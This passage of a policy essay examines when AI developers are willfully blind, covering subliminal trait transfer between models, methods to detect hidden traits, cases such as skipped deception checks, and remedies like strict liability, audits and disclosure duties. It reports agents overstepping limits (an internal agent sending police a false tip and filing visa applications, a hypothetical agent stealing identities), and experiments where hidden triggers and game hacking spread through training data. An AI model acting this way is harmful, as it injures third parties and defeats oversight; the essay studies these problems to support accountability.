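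The privacy defense is stronger for logs of what people type into a chatbot, which may reveal their illnesses, debts or marital problems. Hackers can steal stored logs, and courts can order a company to hand them over. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a law that made telecom companies keep records of who had contacted whom for at least six months, even though the records could help police investigate serious crimes. A company that deletes its users' conversations is acting on the same concern. But it can often delete what users wrote and keep a record of what its AI agents did, or have software check the logs before deleting them.

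### Would the check reveal anything?

Even a developer that read every line of its training data could miss something important. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts how Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Teachers the team had trained to misbehave more broadly also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers.

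The teacher model's preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it generates. Because the student starts from the same weights, training it to imitate those numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways, even if nobody hid a message in them.

Gisler and colleagues tested the same effect with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins rephrased sentences unrelated to animals, and two other models checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Training a student model on the rephrased sentences raised its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences were negative about dolphins, for example calling them "vicious bullies". The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

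More worrying traits can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by hacking the game. A student trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

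It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences transferred when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, but not when they retrained all its weights. The effect also tended to disappear when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on the set-up.

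A developer that doesn't read number sequences for signs of a love of owls is not avoiding the truth, since it would find only numbers. But it can track where the data came from and test the model that wrote it, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. This is often easy for a developer that trains on its own models' output.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for a trait without knowing what it is. The teacher model writes several datasets for different tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the base model on each one, then look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy. Suppose training moves the copies an average of five units toward some useful skill, with a variance of 4 across datasets, and one unit toward the trait, with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the method in effect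 divides each average by its variance. This gives 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the trait stands out.

The researchers can then exaggerate that change and watch how the model behaves. They need this step because the method always points to something, even if there is no trait. So far they have tried it only on animal preferences. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also found that the adjustments the data would cause during training contain traces of the hidden trait, which auditors might one day use. A developer can't be blamed for not using a method this new. But the fact that reading the data wouldn't have revealed the trait doesn't excuse the developer from testing the teacher, or from searching the same data for pirated books, which are visible.

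### How to judge an excuse

The following list of factors combines the legal test with the moral arguments. No court uses this list, and other people might weigh the factors differently.

- How strong was the suspicion, and was it about this particular file, dataset or model?
- How severe was the possible harm? Severity isn't evidence that anyone avoided the truth, but people should go to more trouble to rule out a grave harm than a minor one.
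- How cheap, quick and reliable was the check? Perrier's score measures only the last two.
- What reason did the person give at the time? After an accident, almost anyone can think of a good reason for not having looked.
- Did the person also stop others from looking? A company that can't afford a check has no financial reason to prevent outsiders from paying for it themselves. It may still have trade secrets or users' privacy to protect.

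Willful blindness requires both a strong suspicion and a feasible check, and severe harm can't make up for the lack of either. The reason for not looking also matters because, as Hellman argues, some reasons justify staying ignorant. A person can sometimes meet the duty to inform oneself without checking, by acting as if the suspicion were true. For example, a developer can throw out every suspicious image.

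### Five cases

Suppose a student downloads the original, uncleaned LAION-5B image dataset for a class project after reading a public warning that it contains links to child abuse images. Outsiders validated about one such link in every 5.8 million. If she downloads a million images at random and all the links still work, she has about a 16 percent chance of getting at least one of those images. If she downloads everything, she is almost certain to. She is reckless either way, because the harm is grave and she could use the cleaned version instead. But she isn't willfully blind, since she has no lawful way to check the pictures herself. She would be willfully blind if she saw the headline and deliberately didn't read on in case it was about her dataset. People may reasonably disagree about how much her supervisor is to blame.

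A lab buys text from a vendor that guarantees by contract that it obtained everything lawfully, and the lab decides not to sample the data. If 1 percent of the files had obvious signs of piracy, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such file about 95 percent of the time, so checking would take little work. The lab is probably negligent, but it isn't willfully blind if it honestly believes the vendor. It is willfully blind if its staff strongly suspected piracy, perhaps because the price was far too low for licensed books, and it accepted the guarantee to avoid finding out. The guarantee helps settle who pays if the data is unlawful, but it is only weak evidence of what the data contains. Some people will think even "negligent" is too harsh, since businesses routinely rely on suppliers' promises.

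A firm that deletes its AI agents' logs after a week to protect users' privacy is acting reasonably if software reviews the logs first and the firm keeps any that it flags. If nothing reviews them, the firm is careless, and it is reckless if it knows that its agents have caused serious harm before. OpenAI found the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, by which time a firm that deleted unreviewed logs after a week would have had none left to search. The firm is willfully blind only if it strongly suspects that the logs contain evidence of wrongdoing and deletes them to avoid finding it. If it keeps the same users' conversations for years to train new models, privacy probably isn't its real reason for deleting the logs. Even when a firm is honest, privacy advocates and security engineers will disagree about how long it should keep them.

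Another lab skips an interpretability check for deception because it raises many false alarms. Suppose the check catches 90 percent of deceptive models but also flags 20 percent of honest ones. If the lab initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model is deceptive, an alarm raises this to only about 4 percent:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04

Skipping the check is then reasonable, particularly if the lab spends the time on better tests. But if staff have caught the model lying and put the chance at 30 percent, an alarm raises it to about 66 percent, and skipping an easy check looks reckless. It still isn't clearly willful blindness, because 30 percent may be too weak a suspicion and the check wouldn't settle the question. Amazon's reviewers could confirm or dismiss each alarm by looking at the picture, but experts disagree about whether a lab could follow up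 an alarm about deception nearly as well.

In the last case, a lab's own staff think a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they warn managers that it would probably fail a cheap safety test. The managers postpone the test until after release. This is willful blindness, and it is the clearest of the five cases. The people who know the model best have given the managers a strong suspicion, the harm could be enormous, and cost can't explain the delay. Planning to run the test later is no defense, because the managers need the result when they decide whether to release the model. The charge of willful blindness would be stronger if they had also kept outside testers away.

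The managers would have a good defense if they had assumed that the model would fail and had already taken every precaution that a failed test requires. Otherwise, releasing the model was reckless, and people can reasonably disagree only about whether the managers were also willfully blind. "Probably" might mean 55 percent, which some judges wouldn't consider a high probability, and Judge Kleinfeld would want proof that the managers hoped to be able to deny knowing, not just to meet a launch date.

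## What would make looking the safer choice?

A manager who postpones a dangerous-capability test until after release may have judged correctly that a bad result would hurt the company more than having no result. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to change this incentive. Some would make ignorance riskier or testing less risky, and others would take the decision away from the company.

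### Paying for harm regardless of knowledge

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, whatever it knew and however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person whose dynamite showers someone with rubble and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand, who must both pay even if they took reasonable precautions. In the earlier cost example, testing was cheaper when the company had to pay in full because ignorance was no defense.

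In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that negligence law requires too little of AI developers. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects them to ask equally narrow questions about AI, such as whether a developer used established safety techniques. A developer could then run the usual tests, skip an unusual one that its staff expect the model to fail, and still look careful. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to run any test that saves more in damages than it costs.

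Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that applies this idea. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals strangers' identities. Under current law, the victims may have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort (a civil wrong) if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

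In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, so they could also hold that a developer was negligent to release a model at all. Ramakrishnan would let jurors infer negligence when a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The victim could then get the case before a jury without internal test results, so the developer would gain less by not having any.

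Strict liability was gaining support by October 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents, according to Kahn (2026) in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. In July, Porcaro (2026) had argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that American law already has a suitable category for advanced AI, since no one can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

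Not everyone who favours liability means strict liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using that as an argument against regulation.

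American judges probably won't introduce strict liability for AI on their own. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Even product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball explains that since 1998 the leading American guidance for judges has treated design defects more like negligence, by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement. A separate EU directive on defective products, which applies from December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from faulty commercial AI software.

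### What strict liability doesn't fix

Even under strict liability, a company that knew of a danger and went ahead may have to pay punitive damages, and Ramakrishnan expects juries to award more for pain and suffering too. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicts that AI companies' lawyers will push them to be less candid about risks. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but companies would then have less reason to be careful.

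Strict liability also makes ignorance about which system caused a harm more valuable to a developer, because the victim still has to prove which one did. If a criminal attacks a hospital using a model on the developer's own servers, the logs may show it, but there may be no log if the developer has published the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a reason to publish the weights, the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, the developer must weigh that advantage against the chance that a court finds the release careless, but under strict liability carelessness doesn't affect whether it must pay.

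Kahn raises the opposite worry, that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A small developer might stop publishing weights if it had to pay for harm strangers caused with copies it can't monitor or recall. Either could happen, depending on how often victims can trace an attack to a particular model. Open developers face ruinous claims if tracing usually works, but if it usually fails, they can avoid paying by releasing their models openly.

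Some disasters would also cost more than a company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, which might differ in how much testing they include. The last two columns add the price of each regime to the damages the developer should expect to pay under strict liability.

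| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Total if it could pay $200bn | Total if it can pay only $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

A developer that could pay in full would choose the comprehensive regime, but one that would go bankrupt first would choose the basic regime because it can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better here because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. On these figures, that works if courts accept the advanced regime as careful enough, since it would then cost the developer $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic one. If courts insist on the comprehensive regime, the developer would still rather save the money and risk bankruptcy.

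Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. Compensation can also make potential victims less careful. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarises an economic model by Joshua Gans in which both attackers and defenders buy AI services. In the model, compensating victims weakens their defences and raises attackers' profits, so full liability isn't always best.

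Insurance could help with claims that a company can't afford, but *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) argues that it probably won't work without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier labs insure one another through a mutual company, which would enforce safety standards and have labs review each other's incidents. Each lab would have money at stake if another failed to look, although rivals might also agree to standards that suit all of them.

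### Protecting those who test

A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects people who meet set conditions, could also make looking less risky. It is most clearly needed where the test itself could be a crime, as when a developer prompts an image generator to see whether it will produce CSAM.

In November 2025, the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests without breaking the law. This would remove a good excuse for not testing, but it wouldn't give a reluctant developer a reason to test. The children's charity NSPCC wanted developers to be required to use the new power.

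American proposals often protect companies from liability for harm as well as for testing. Ball sketches two compromises. In one, developers accept a central regulator in return for full protection from lawsuits or firm limits on them. In the other, a company is effectively safe from liability if it follows best practices set by the industry or a standards body. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a similar bargain, with immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. In principle, a company that can't be sued over what it finds has less reason to hide it.

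Such protection could turn into immunity for companies that have learned very little. If the standard lists ten tests, a protected company has no legal reason to run an eleventh, even if its staff strongly suspect the model would fail it. Section 230 went further and protected online services whether they moderated or not. An AI safe harbour could prevent this by excluding any company that strongly suspected a specific problem and deliberately avoided confirming it. But courts would then have to decide who was willfully blind, which is hard to prove.

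Ball sees other weaknesses, since regulators are open to political pressure and courts have gradually eroded earlier limits on liability. A reader of the essay added that American carmakers already follow demanding international safety standards to sell in Europe but still get sued at home. The protection won't change what companies do if they don't trust it.

A narrower safe harbour would protect companies that look for problems but keep them liable for any harm they cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, while ensuring that victims still have someone to sue. Legislators could extend this protection to a company's own tests by barring plaintiffs from using a bad result against a company that promptly fixed the problem. A company that ignored the problem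 would get no protection. Similarly, plaintiffs in American courts generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent.

### Duties to test and disclose

Legislators can also require companies to look, or at least to publish what they know. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using the European Commission's template.

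In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five of these summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers. Four were adequate, and the best was for Apertus, a Swiss model. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi, was inadequate. As of March 2026, they found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, some of which had published only a paragraph or two about their data. If small research teams can write an adequate summary, large companies have little reason to say it costs too much.

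Blankvoort and colleagues presume that the companies were taking advantage of the duty's first year, when the Commission couldn't enforce it. That explanation is plausible but unproven. It would also mean that the companies were openly failing to comply, not being willfully blind, because a company usually knows which datasets it downloaded. Requiring a summary also does little to make developers learn what their data contains, because a developer can truthfully write that it used Common Crawl without checking a single page for medical records.

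The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models itself as well as ask for documents. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), it gained this power on 2 August, along with powers to restrict the models' sale and to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that skips a test can therefore no longer be sure that nobody else will run it. How much this changes depends on how often the Commission evaluates models and whether it has the staff to test them as well as the labs can.

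California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Ramakrishnan notes that the law defines such risk to include a model acting largely on its own to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder or theft if a human did it. A developer can't leave this risk out of its summary, but it still chooses most of the tests and how thoroughly to run them.

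Requiring companies to report incidents without requiring them to search for them can discourage searching. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences, according to Eastland. Anthropic had just revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn writes that Anthropic apparently discovered this only by reviewing its logs months later. A company that never reads its old logs will have fewer incidents to disclose, so a reporting rule works better if it also requires companies to search their logs at set times.

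Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could add extra damages when a developer harms someone and took no reasonable steps to discover or disclose the incident. The developer would then pay specifically for failing to look, and the victim wouldn't have to prove that the company wanted to stay ignorant. But these damages would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so Ramakrishnan concludes that developers must have a legal duty to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts checking their work.

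Weil objects to detailed rules because regulators have to know in advance which precautions matter, and companies have little reason to do more than the rules require. This objection is strongest for new risks and weak for hash matching, where the check is well established and the target is clear.

### Letting someone else choose the tests

An outside auditor can choose the tests in the company's place, and doesn't lose a product launch if the model fails. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to non-public information about a developer, including model internals, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor with that access could notice the tests a lab cancelled as well as those it ran.

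Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is the best that auditors achieve today. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's word and a wider view of its risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4.

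If the lab controls what the auditor sees, an audit at the first level could be worth as little as the patent search in *Global-Tech*, where the lawyer didn't know that the fryer was a copy.

Outside audits are about to become more common in the US. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. An early start is still useful, but a company could choose an auditor who asks for little access.

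Independence is a harder problem. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the frontier labs founded and now staff many leading testing organisations, and some may still own shares in the labs. These organisations also need the labs' permission to see the models, so an auditor who reports too much bad news may lose access. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the US.

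### Employees and declined tests

When a manager rejects a test in conversation, auditors can't find the refusal, but employees may know about it. Meta's lawyers allegedly blocked studies, and the public learned of them because researchers came forward. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such protection makes avoidance riskier because anyone who hears an order not to look could report it.

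Whistleblower protection doesn't help if nobody inside the company suspects anything. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic dangers, so it may not cover an engineer whose manager told her not to check a dataset for pirated books. The company may also have had a good reason for its decision that the whistleblower never heard.

A company could keep a simple record of each safety test that staff formally proposed and a manager declined. The record would include what the test was meant to find, how likely staff thought a bad result was, what the test would have cost, and why the manager said no. A lab that skipped a noisy interpretability check to pay for a better test could use the record to show it had a good reason, while a manager who wanted deniability would have to write down either a false reason or an incriminating one.

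If their proposals are recorded, firms might stop proposing tests. Lawyers who already worry about candid documents would probably tell staff to raise ideas only in person, leaving the company with a clean record and less testing. This risk seems serious enough that a record of the company's own proposals shouldn't be the only safeguard.

It would work better if some of the proposals came from outside. An auditor or regulator could keep a list of standard tests, and the developer would have to report whether it had run each one, declined it for a stated reason or found that it didn't apply. Blank entries would then be visible. Ramakrishnan suggests penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer used. That idea could supply part of the list, since labs would have to report on tests that other labs run. Staff could still keep quiet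 about unusual tests that only they would think of, and the public would depend on whistleblowers to learn about those.

### What an outsider has to see

The remedies need different kinds of evidence to work.

| Remedy | What an outsider must be able to observe | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm, and whose system caused it | Harm that nobody can trace |
| Safe harbour for testing | That the tester followed the conditions | Whether a company chose not to test |
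| Duty to publish | Whether the document exists and is accurate | Anything the company never examined |
| Duty to test | That the test took place, and how thorough it was | Problems outside the required tests |
| Outside audit | Models, internal records and staff | Whatever the company withholds from the auditor |
| Whistleblower protection | What an employee is willing to reveal | Decisions that no willing witness knew about |
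| Record of declined tests | The record, and an independent list to compare it with | Tests that nobody proposed |

Strict liability requires the least knowledge of what happened inside the company, so it suits harms that victims can trace, such as an agent's break-in at another firm. It works poorly for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because outsiders may never learn which model helped, and the developer may be unable to pay. For that risk, someone outside the company needs the power to demand a test before release and enough access to tell whether the company ran it properly.
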